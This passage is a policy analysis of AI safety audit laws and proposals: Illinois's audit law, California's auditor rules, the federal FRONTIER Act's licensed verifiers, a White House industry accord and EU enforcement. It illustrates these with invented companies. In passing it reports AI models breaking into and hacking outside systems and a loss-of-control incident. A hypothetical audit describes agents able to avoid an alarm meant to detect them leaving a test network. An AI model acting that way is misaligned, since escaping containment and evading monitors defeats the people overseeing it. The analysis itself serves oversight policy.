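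OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the Illinois legislation. The technology trade groups NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work*. Google, xAI and Meta did not immediately reply to NBC News's request for comment, according to the extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Illinois passes landmark legislation requiring AI safety audits*. New York's legislature had passed a similar audit requirement, but negotiators removed it after months of talks in which, the NYU centre writes, industry had heavy influence.

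The two developers had practical reasons to support the bill. Schweikert (2026) reported in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* that industry lobbyists wanted a "de facto" national standard, and a third state with nearly the same rules helps to create one. The audit also required little change from Anthropic, whose policy already provides for a yearly outside review of procedural compliance. The company may sincerely want audits, but its support for this one doesn't show that it would accept a law that let an outsider judge its thresholds too lenient.

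Levi and colleagues complain of an emerging patchwork of state laws. Their concern is fair if states begin to diverge, but weaker for the California, New York and Illinois laws. Latham & Watkins expects companies that already comply with the first two to need only modest changes to comply with the third, apart from the audit.

Pritzker signed the act despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to any state regulation of AI developers. He said that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling because many of them were "captive to special interests" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). A developer may follow equivalent federal rules instead of the act if those rules require audits at least as strict. Congress could also override the act.

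### Who checks the auditors

Illinois requires auditors to be competent, but it doesn't license them or inspect their work. California and Virginia have started to consider who should be allowed to do such audits, though neither requires developers to have one.

On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two bills on auditors. The first, SB 813, covers independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government recognises as qualified to assess AI developers. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for IVOs and procedures for suspending them. An IVO will need experts in assessing AI risk and must be free of the developer's control. It may charge market rates, but its fee can't depend on the result.

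*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the system voluntary, so no developer has to hire an IVO. A developer might still want an assessment in case someone sues it, because a court may treat an audit that met a recognised standard as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

An earlier, more ambitious version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to write both minimum standards, based on the law, and "advanced safety standards" for systems that went well beyond them, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Assessors could have used the advanced standards to judge whether a company's precautions were good as well as legal. The final law has neither the commission nor the two levels of standards.

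California's other new law, AB 1405, regulates anyone who audits an AI system's controls for compliance with state law. The law, as published in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), sets up a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or carry out such an audit without registering. Auditors may not check their own work or seek a job with the company during the audit. Anyone who helped run the activity under audit must wait 12 months before joining the audit team. The report must list any important gaps in the auditor's evidence or access, so a reader could see what the company withheld.

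These rules on conflicts of interest are much more detailed than Illinois's. But the final version dropped a ban on auditors taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. An auditor could start work at Larkfield immediately after finishing a favourable report, as long as they hadn't discussed the job during the audit.

Registration is also much easier to get than a licence. An auditor pays a fee and submits details such as her certifications and working methods, but she doesn't have to pass a test. The agency can investigate complaints and remove auditors who break the rules, but the law doesn't provide for routine re-checks of auditors' work like those in Gujarat or at the PCAOB. Licensed accountants can meet many of the requirements by following their own profession's rules.

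Virginia has only commissioned a study. Its governor approved HB 797 on 8 April 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026). The bill directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to examine whether a system of IVOs would be feasible and what effect it would have. The commission's report was due by 1 November, according to PRIA, a policy-tracking service. The Transparency Coalition says in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* that Virginia's legislators could consider a licensing bill in early 2027. The coalition campaigns for such laws, and its staff commented on the wording of the Illinois bill and testified in favour of audit standards in California.

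California's criteria for IVOs are due on the day Illinois's audits begin, and California's registry may not open until a year later. The first Illinois auditors will therefore probably start work before any state has decided who is qualified.

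## The FRONTIER Act and licensed verifiers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill numbered H.R. 9925, would go further than Illinois by having outsiders judge whether the largest developers' precautions are good enough. It would require those developers to hire independent verification organisations (IVOs) licensed by the Commerce Department. In California, hiring an IVO is voluntary.

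Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 with two more sponsors from each party. It has not become law. As of September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no action after the bill's referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported that one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to take up the bill that month and add rules on containing AI models. The bill will die if it is not enacted before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors may have to reintroduce it.

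### The draft that came first

On 4 June, Obernolte and Trahan had released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that also covered jobs, cybersecurity and research. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), IVOs licensed by CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, would have checked both compliance and adequacy twice a year. The draft would also have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years.

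That last part drew most of the opposition. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against it, according to Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill. The leaders of two unions called the draft "a giveaway to the AI industry", as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported.

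Seven weeks later the sponsors returned with a shorter bill that would override fewer state laws. The consumer group Public Knowledge, which had opposed the draft, now backed the sponsors, according to *ICYMI* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. But the sponsors also removed the draft's whistleblower protections and its funding for CAISI.

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in the same week. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), co-sponsor Erin Houchin called the break-in the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

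### Who would need a verifier

The FRONTIER Act would require any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to publish a report with each new model and tell the government about serious incidents within 72 hours. Losing control of a model counts as an incident even if nobody gets hurt, so the bill would probably have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which Illinois's definition might miss. Parshall (2026) reads the clause the same way in *Congress moves at tech pace* but wants the sponsors to define "loss of control" to remove doubt.

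Whether a company also needs outside review depends on its finances over the previous 36 months, counted together with its affiliates:

- A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire a third party every year for a compliance audit much like Illinois's.
- A "very large" developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. It must do all of the above and also retain a licensed IVO for continuing assessment. Parshall, who runs the Canary Institute for AI Policy, estimates that about five companies qualify.

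A company must meet both the revenue test and the spending test. The table applies them to Larkfield and two other invented companies, all of which have trained models above the computing threshold.

| Company | Revenue, 36 months | AI spending, 36 months | Outside review required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield | $8 billion | $15 billion | Yearly compliance audit and continuing IVO assessment |
| Tolland | $2 billion | $12 billion | Yearly compliance audit |
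| Quillon | $20 million | $12 billion | None |

Quillon has spent as much as Tolland but has almost nothing on sale, so the Act would not require it to have an outside review, however dangerous its model is. It would still have to report incidents, an improvement on the June draft, which Parshall had criticised for leaving out rich companies with no revenue. King wants Congress to let either spending or sales put a company in the top tier. That would be better, because spending is a much better guide to a model's capability than sales.

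Officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them. King points out that better training methods may let a company build an equally capable model with less computing power, and the law might then no longer cover that company.

The compliance audit would be somewhat stronger than Illinois's because the government would set minimum requirements for the frameworks. Larkfield might then find it harder to replace firm promises with vague ones, though how much harder would depend on regulations that nobody has written yet.

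### Getting and losing a licence

An organisation that wants to become an IVO must submit a plan to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The plan sets out the tests and measures the organisation will use, how it will recommend fixes and check that companies make them, and how it will keep its methods up to date. The plan also lists any subcontractors and the technical qualifications of everyone who will do the work. The Under Secretary may grant a licence only if every part of the plan is adequate and the applicant has shown that it is independent of the AI industry.

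An IVO can subcontract part of an assessment to specialists but remains responsible for all of it.

The way IVOs would earn money makes it hard for them to be independent of the industry. According to King, each developer would retain an IVO "of its choice", and IVOs would compete partly on price. If about five companies need one, an IVO could easily depend on a single client for much of its income. The bill's rules on compliance auditors' finances match Illinois's, but it leaves IVOs' conflicts of interest to regulations. Those regulations must at least require IVOs to report their sources of income.

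The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if the IVO's plan was misleading, it seriously departs from the plan, it loses its independence or its methods become obsolete. The Under Secretary must also revoke the licence if models the IVO verified turn out to lack acceptable protection against catastrophe. An IVO can avoid revocation on this last ground by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended adequate fixes, and that the failure occurred because the developer didn't make them.

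Suppose Larkfield's IVO reports in March that textbook questions can't show whether the model would help an amateur rescue a failed experiment. It recommends a laboratory trial with volunteers and tighter limits on the model's help with biology until the results are in. Larkfield does neither, and in October someone uses the model to make a pathogen. The IVO keeps its licence, but would have lost it if it had accepted the textbook questions.

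The exception gives an IVO a strong reason to put bad news in writing. It may also encourage IVOs to write long lists of routine warnings in the hope that one covers whatever goes wrong. A vague warning shouldn't qualify for the exception, though, because the IVO must also have recommended a fix that would have worked.

In the formula from the Gujarat section, the threat of losing a licence makes P, the penalty for a false report, very large. But p, the chance of exposure, may still be small, because catastrophes are so rare that a careless IVO could go years without one. The Under Secretary could raise p by ordering extra assessments to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings. These could work like the unannounced re-checks in Gujarat, but the bill doesn't set a minimum number of them.

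Victims of a catastrophe would have little chance of suing the IVO. It is immune unless they can prove by clear and convincing evidence that its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury, and an IVO that followed the rules can't be guilty of wilful misconduct. This immunity is much broader than the limited protection in the January blueprint, and it removes a threat that might have deterred IVOs from being careless.

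### From the assessment to the company's reply

A very large developer must give its IVO prompt access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The developer may impose only narrow security rules that protect trade secrets and confidential business information, and the IVO must report any serious limit on its access. The assessment also covers models a company uses only internally. A company that refused access could face a fine of up to $1 million a day, whereas Anthropic could turn down METR's requests without penalty.

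The IVO decides how often to report, but must do so at least every six months. Each report starts a short timetable:

1. The IVO sends the full report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time.
2. Within 14 days, the company tells the IVO in writing what it has done, or intends to do, about the recommendations.
3. Within another seven days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
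4. Within 30 days of getting the report, the company sends the opinion and a summary of the main findings to the Under Secretary. It also publishes its own summary and a redacted copy of the report.

If the IVO decides that an earlier reassuring finding no longer holds, perhaps because a model has developed a new ability, the IVO must report this within seven days.

Because the company and the government receive the final report at the same time, the company can't negotiate over it before the government sees it. The company also has less control over what the public reads than Anthropic had over METR's work. Federal and participating state officials can challenge a redaction as too broad, and the Under Secretary then has 30 days to compare the redaction with the full report and decide whether it is justified.

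The bill's weak point is that it sets fines for failing to reply to an IVO's advice, but none for rejecting it. Larkfield could answer the March report by promising to study the matter. The IVO would call this inadequate and the Under Secretary would read its opinion, but Larkfield would go on selling the model. The Under Secretary must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", but this phrase appears among the rules for IVOs and may not apply to developers.

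Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) complained in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no existing law or proposal required a developer's safety practices to deal adequately with the risks. The complaint applies to the FRONTIER Act, which would require a very large developer to have an outsider assess whether its precautions are adequate, but wouldn't directly require them to be adequate. Fathom, a nonprofit that has campaigned for IVOs across the country, supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix problems early.

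### Do the benefits outweigh the risk?

The IVO judges whether a company has reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as precautions good enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Its definition of a catastrophe is close to Illinois's.

If B is the expected benefit, p the chance of a catastrophe and L the harm it would do, a model passes when

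B > p × L

Suppose Larkfield's model will bring $20 billion in benefits, and the catastrophe to worry about is a pathogen that kills a million people. If each life counts as $10 million, which is roughly the value American regulators use, L is $10 trillion. The model passes if the chance of catastrophe is below

$20 billion / $10 trillion = 0.2 per cent

If one expert puts the chance at 1 in 10,000, the expected harm is $1 billion and the model passes easily, but if another puts it at 1 in 100, the expected harm is $100 billion and the model fails badly. As Toner told the Senate, the field has no neutral way to settle such disagreements. Drug regulators also weigh benefits against risks, but they can count recoveries and side effects in trials, whereas nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes.

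Even with perfect estimates, a model with $1 trillion in benefits would pass the test with almost a 10 per cent chance of killing a million people. The test also doesn't require cheap improvements. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.1 per cent, Larkfield's expected harm is $10 billion and its model passes. A $50 million filter that halved the risk would prevent $5 billion of expected harm, but Larkfield wouldn't have to install it. British workplace safety law, by contrast, requires employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, a standard that would almost certainly require such a filter.

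The definition also leaves open whose benefits count and what to compare them with. If Tolland already sells a similar model, Larkfield's may benefit the public very little, even if it is very profitable for Larkfield.

An IVO could still do useful work without settling any of this. An assessor needs expertise in biology, but not a value for L, to find that Larkfield's biology questions can't detect the danger they are meant to. In practice, most IVOs will probably look for serious gaps of this kind and treat the formal test as secondary. The bill directs the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for assessments, which could include a maximum acceptable probability for the worst outcomes. Without a limit of this kind, two honest IVOs could reach opposite conclusions about the same company, and the company would have good reason to look for the more optimistic one.

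ARI objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill leaves companies to weigh costs against benefits and decide whether to release a dangerous model. This is only partly true of Larkfield, which would still make the decision but whose IVO would review its reasoning, and wholly true of Tolland, which needs only a compliance audit.

### The power to stop a model

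The Secretary of Commerce could order any frontier developer to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Parshall notes that no earlier federal bill would have let anyone turn off a frontier model.

The Secretary would begin with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. Except in an emergency, the company would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem first. The company would then have ten days to ask for a hearing, where the government would have to show adequate evidence for the order. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding based on the facts at the time. A company that disobeyed could face a fine of up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could face ten years in prison. An order would also cover modified versions of the model, and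 later models trained substantially on its outputs, so Larkfield couldn't avoid one by fine-tuning the model and renaming it.

An IVO that finds such a danger must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, though the Secretary does not have to act on the referral. Parshall warns that this referral is the only compulsory route to an emergency order, and it covers only the five or so companies with IVOs. The Secretary could act against Quillon too, but would have to learn of the danger from Quillon's incident reports or from a member of the public.

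The bill would also create few powers to investigate incidents. Parshall compares it with aviation, where one office collects confidential reports and the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and can subpoena evidence. The bill provides for confidential reports but has no equivalent of the Board. After an incident, the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment of Larkfield, which would partly fill the gap, but not of Tolland or Quillon.

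The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect companies from improvised or politically motivated bans. But if the Commerce Secretary were slow or unwilling to act, no other part of the government could step in on those grounds.

### What would happen to the state laws

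The bill would stop states from imposing their own disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting rules on AI developers when those rules concern catastrophic risk. States could still protect children, set conditions for the AI they buy and regulate how businesses use AI.

The bill's text refers to "new substantive obligations", which King takes to mean new state laws. But Parshall reports that the sponsors' summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws among those the bill would override. If the bill does override them, Illinois's audit might never take place.

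The override would take effect immediately, but the federal requirements replacing the overridden laws would come later. Large developers would have a year to publish their frameworks and hire compliance auditors. Very large developers would have to retain an IVO within a year of the first licence being granted to an IVO that can take on a client. If the licensing rules took the full 180 days allowed and the first licence came six months later, Larkfield wouldn't need an IVO until about two years after the bill became law. The first report could come six months after that.

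Even this timetable may be optimistic. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the bill creates the Under Secretary's post in a single line of its definitions, with no budget and no special powers to hire experts. The June draft would have given CAISI $100 million a year for three years and let it pay technical staff above normal government rates. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen said that without federal workers to enforce that draft, "it's just words on paper". His warning applies even more to the bill that replaced it.

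AVERI, the institute behind the January blueprint, praised the bill but wants state laws to stay in force until the federal system is ready, according to *What They're Saying* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. That change would be an easy improvement. Parshall adds that if a court struck down the federal duties, the ban on state rules could remain in force without them. ARI also objects that the ban has no end date.

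The bill doesn't protect whistleblowers, although it lets any member of the public send the government a confidential incident report. As Parshall puts it, employees could report what they had seen, but "they just can't keep their job afterward". The areas where the bill preempts state law don't include whistleblowing, so the protections in California and Illinois might survive.

### Competing for the developer or for the truth

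The idea of competing verifiers goes back at least to April 2023, when the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. The government would set goals, and licensed private regulators would compete to find the best ways of meeting them. King argues that a law containing today's technical standards would soon be outdated, whereas IVOs could update their methods as models change. They could also hire people the government can't easily recruit, such as former engineers from AI companies and veterans of the insurance industry. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, likewise argues against trying to "write the perfect rules and freezing them in place".

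The argument for flexibility is strong. Tests that were useful a year ago are already too easy for the best models, and Congress can't pass a new law every time that happens. The argument for competition is weaker, because the market's results depend on what customers want. King expects IVOs to strive for excellence because no developer would choose one that was known to be slow or incompetent, or that charged more. But a developer may also call an IVO slow because it insists on a three-month laboratory trial. The competitive market for audits of Gujarat's factories produced cheap audits that were often false.

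A developer might still pay for a strict IVO if insurers or investors trusted its reports more. The bill also puts some pressure on IVOs to be strict, through revocable licences, extra assessments and a yearly study by Congress's auditors of whether IVOs are really independent. None of this stops Larkfield from replacing an IVO that keeps finding problems. Assigning IVOs to developers at random would prevent that, but the sponsors didn't include it in the bill.

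The small number of qualified firms also creates a practical problem. The first licence would start the compliance period for every very large developer, even if that IVO could take only one client. Five companies might then have to compete for one or two IVOs, which could charge high prices and spread their few experts thinly. Officials might also hesitate to revoke a licence if no other IVO could take over the work.

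The industry has objected more to the intrusion than to the cost. NetChoice, a technology trade group, said that the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing rules could put trade secrets at risk. The concern is legitimate, since an IVO might work for two rivals and see confidential material from both. The cost is harder to object to. A company in the top tier has spent an average of at least $3.3 billion a year on AI, so even a $10 million assessment would be no more than 0.3 per cent of that.

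OpenAI also wants federal rules, and it published a blueprint for a national framework in the same week as the June draft (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). But none of the endorsements of the FRONTIER Act that Trahan's office collected came from OpenAI or any other frontier developer. OpenAI's general support for federal regulation therefore isn't evidence that it supports licensed verifiers.

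Government inspectors would avoid the worst conflict of interest, but they are hard to recruit and can lose political support. Parshall describes the Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal body that investigated a serious breach at Microsoft in 2024. No law established the board, and the government dissolved it in January 2025 during another investigation.

Congress could combine the two approaches. King wants CAISI to have enough money to develop tests that everyone respects, while private IVOs carry out the assessments. With shared tests, officials could compare IVOs' results and notice if one was consistently lenient. The bill doesn't mention CAISI.

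### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined his own ideas for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies. He also wanted the government to be able to block risky training, and companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposed a general pause.

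The first three proposals overlap with the FRONTIER Act, although an IVO wouldn't have to keep staff at the company every day, as METR does at Anthropic. The waiting period would be new. An IVO that reports every six months could easily find that Larkfield had already used a model to build its successor. A compulsory wait would give the IVO time to examine the model first, but 60 days is enough for a serious assessment only if the IVO already knows the company well.

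David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in December in *AI leaders beg*. The phrase describes companies bending regulation to their own advantage, often by supporting rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. The suspicion is reasonable because Anthropic has a commercial interest in how Congress writes the law. But a wait that applied only to much stronger models would mainly restrain the companies with the best models, including Anthropic. It could also protect Anthropic's lead if a rival about to overtake it also had to wait.

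## The White House accord of September 2026

While the FRONTIER Act was in committee, six companies agreed to outside audits that no law required. On 29 September 2026, executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia met President Trump and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document with commitments on the first page and signatures on the second. "Super intelligence" here means AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*. Trump signed an order the same day to replace the older term, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

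The accord followed break-ins that year by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. By then, the number of break-ins by Anthropic's models had risen to four (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

Like the June order on testing, the accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. This was deliberate; the vice president said the administration preferred to work with AI companies rather than regulate them, Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*.

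### The four layers

Companies that train and deploy frontier models are supposed to set up four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and after deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
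3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

At Larkfield, the first layer would include the biology test and an alarm that sounds when an AI agent leaves its test network. The internal team would notice that the virologists had stopped after four days and call them back. The outside auditor would examine the biology test and the alarm. If she reported a fault and nobody fixed it, the board committee would ask the chief executive why.

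The first layer starts during training, so the auditor could look at the stage of development where the year's worst accidents happened.

The fourth layer addresses a failure that was in the news that day. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, The New York Times had just reported that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes the internal team as "empowered", but the executives who empower it can also ignore it. A committee that hears from the team directly would at least know about the warnings.

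Listed American companies have a similar arrangement for their accounts. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires a committee of independent directors to hire, pay and oversee the financial auditor. The accord's committee receives the safety auditor's reports, but the four layers don't give it the sole right to choose the auditor, so the managers whose work is under review could do so.

### Hired by December, finished whenever

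The accord originally had no deadlines. The companies agreed to some on 3 December, at a meeting with the government's new Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Clayton used to chair the SEC, which oversees the auditors' regulator, so he knows how financial audits work.

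Stan lists what each company agreed to do:

| By | What the company should have |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Its own staff team watching over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | An outside auditor under contract |
| 31 December 2026 | A public plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Minimum standards of its own for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | A first compliance review by independent directors (an aim only) |

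The board review is the least firm of these commitments. The companies "will aim" to hold it, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

The accord sets no date for finishing an audit. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, hold its board meeting a month later and meet every deadline before the auditor had found anything. Even the least thorough audit described in the January blueprint takes from a few weeks to a few months. The first board reviews will therefore probably confirm that the company has a team, an auditor and a plan, but provide little evidence about whether its controls work.

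The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because the auditor may start a month before the company must have any minimum standards for the auditor to check. The standards are internal, so each company can write its own.

The listed commitments don't name an auditor for any of the six companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have obvious candidates, since METR already works inside Anthropic, and OpenAI has announced four organisations for its embedded assessments. But both companies made those arrangements outside the accord, and an evaluator who studies one question in depth may not assess all of a company's controls.

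### What the accord leaves open

Desai welcomed the accord in November but criticised it for not defining who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She suggests accreditation as one remedy, which would bring business to accredited firms like her own, Schellman. But her criticism is correct whatever her motive, and the December deadlines didn't fill the gaps.

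The choice between an "auditor or evaluator" is already wide, and Desai concedes that neither background qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system. She points to a joint product from the American accountants' institute and the AI Underwriting Company, one of AVERI's donors. It combines a standard examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. The combination is sensible, but the accord does not require it.

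Independence could mean no more than that the auditor isn't an employee. Desai gives the example of a firm assessing controls it helped to design. Such a firm has a reason to approve its own work, even if it owns no shares in the developer and would never knowingly lie. She wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start and to have their work independently reviewed. Even then, a developer could drop an assessor who upset it, as under Gujarat's old rules.

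The accord is just as vague about what the auditor examines. To decide whether a control "works", an auditor could simply check that staff ran the biology test and recorded the score, which is a compliance audit. The auditor could instead judge whether the test would catch a dangerous model, which is a much harder task and requires an adequacy assessment.

As an example of how much latitude this leaves, two fictional rival companies, Larkfield and Tolland, each hire an auditor in December and receive a report.

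| | Larkfield's audit | Tolland's audit |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | The consulting firm that installed its alarm | A mixed team of auditors and biologists with no earlier business there |
| Time | Three weeks | Nine months |
| Scope | The alarm, chosen by Larkfield | Every control, with the auditors free to add more |
| Access | The manual, the alarm's records and two managers | All models, including internal ones, and any employee |
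| Test | Twenty attempts by an agent to leave the test network | The same, plus a laboratory trial with volunteers |
| Finding | The alarm sounded every time | Agents can avoid the alarm, and the biology test misses real danger |
| Readers | The board committee | The board committee and, in summary, the public |

Each company has hired an outsider to assess whether its controls were working, and each board has received the report. Larkfield can announce that it passed an independent audit. But the result is weak evidence even about the alarm, because an alarm that missed 14 per cent of escapes would still have about a 5 per cent chance of catching all twenty. Tolland knows far more about its own dangers, but it has paid more for a report that makes it look worse. If customers and journalists see only who passed, the accord will favour Larkfield, which asked its auditor for less.

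The two companies could also respond very differently to an unfavorable report. Tolland's directors might postpone a release, while Larkfield's might accept a promise to look into the matter, since a board committee can decide for itself when a problem counts as fixed. Desai wants the assessor to be able to stand by the evidence when a developer disputes a serious finding or tries to narrow the audit's scope. But she lets the developer decide whether the finding calls for more testing, a repair or limits on release. Miranda Bogen told Rubio-Licht that outside testing also needs compulsory repairs and a way to tell outsiders about failed checks, or it may become a "checkbox exercise".

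The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might be the government's one way to punish a broken promise. It can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has often done so when a company broke its published privacy policy. A company that announced an audit and never commissioned one would be taking a real legal risk, unlike Larkfield, which did what it had promised. The administration may not want to use this power, though. Duball noted that Trump left out the FTC when he listed the agencies that could deal with harmful uses of AI.

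### The defence of a voluntary deal

The accord's main advantage is speed. If the companies keep to its dates, they will have auditors about three months after signing, much sooner than under the Illinois law or the FRONTIER Act. A year of early audits would be valuable even if many were shallow, because auditors and companies would both learn how to do the work. That benefit depends on the auditors starting promptly and on someone outside the company finding out how the audits went.

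The list of signatories is also impressive. Amodei, who had been calling for the industry to slow down and had become a target for Trump's supporters, signed alongside Musk, Zuckerberg and Huang. If each company fears that caution will let a rival get ahead, a promise from all of them means more than a promise from one. Larkfield would be more willing to spend nine months on an audit if it knew that Tolland was doing so too. But the accord doesn't give Larkfield that assurance, because a company can meet the commitment with three weeks' work. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop AI models, did not sign, and neither did any Chinese company.

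In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Cato Institute analyst Londoño (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, although he thinks it leaves other questions unanswered. He had objected to the wide discretion the June order gave officials. The accord gives officials much less power over individual companies, so someone who fears political favouritism has good reason to prefer it to the order, though someone who fears that companies will be too lenient with themselves has less reason to.

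The companies also accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the four layers into legislation or regulation, and committed to the layers in the meantime. Zuckerberg and Amodei both called the accord a start. David Sacks, Trump's adviser, sounded more satisfied and praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

A law did not seem close in the autumn of 2026. Trump opposed one, and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, told reporters that progress in AI had "rendered obsolete" the ideas in an earlier congressional report on the technology and that consensus was hard to reach. OpenAI, which was not among the FRONTIER Act's first supporters, backed the bill in mid-September, according to a Politico report that Rubio-Licht cites. So at least one signatory wants compulsory outside review as well as voluntary review. The danger is that opponents of the bill will cite the accord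 as proof that Congress need not act.

Trump gave reporters a different argument for self-policing, saying that the models were so complex that it was very hard for an outsider to examine them. Auditors do face that difficulty, but it is an odd defence of an accord whose third layer calls for outside examination.

### A brokers' regulator for AI

The signatories agreed to meet regularly and work out standards and best practices, so the companies could end up writing the definitions that the accord lacks. An industry body could write them more formally. In July, Demis Hassabis proposed one led by the United States that would test frontier models in a way that was "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous". CNN, which first reported the companies' talks about such a body, said the talks had begun before September's arguments over a slowdown.

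Hassabis's model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation funded by its members' fees. It writes rules for brokerage firms, inspects them, and can fine or expel those that break the rules. A similar body for AI could pay specialists more than the government can, and could change a test without waiting for Congress. A common test would also stop Larkfield from choosing an easy one.

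But FINRA's power is backed by law. American firms that sell securities to the public generally have to join, and an expelled firm loses most of its business. The SEC approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. An AI company that left a purely voluntary body could go on training and selling models as before. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) compared plans that Hassabis, Altman and Amodei had each published by July. All three men wanted independent testing and a body led by the United States, but they disagreed about the federal government's role, which would decide whether the body could punish anyone.

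FINRA also has more than 3,000 member firms, few of which could threaten its budget by leaving. If the six signatories shared the cost of an AI body equally, each would provide about 17 per cent of its funding. The body would have to be willing to fail a model from a company whose money it could hardly do without. Even with its legal powers and broad membership, FINRA missed Bernard Madoff's fraud, although it and its predecessor had regularly examined his brokerage firm.

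In September Musk suggested that rival companies test one another's models before release, and he wanted three or four leading Chinese companies to take part. Rivals have the expertise that most auditors lack, and Tolland wouldn't overlook a fault in Larkfield's model to win Larkfield's business. But Tolland might exaggerate the fault to delay a competitor, or use the test to learn how the model works. If the two companies tested each other's models every few months, they might also become lenient with each other.

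## The European Union's power to inspect

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can demand documents from a frontier AI company that sells its models in the European Union, test those models, order changes and fine the company. Its AI Office carries out most of this work. By contrast, a company that ignores the White House accord faces no penalty. The Commission's powers come from the AI Act of 2024 and took effect on 2 August 2026.

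The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives examples including chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The Act, as passed, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act. The developer's revenue doesn't matter, so Quillon, the invented company that spent $12 billion and sold almost nothing, would have to comply as soon as it put its model on the European market.

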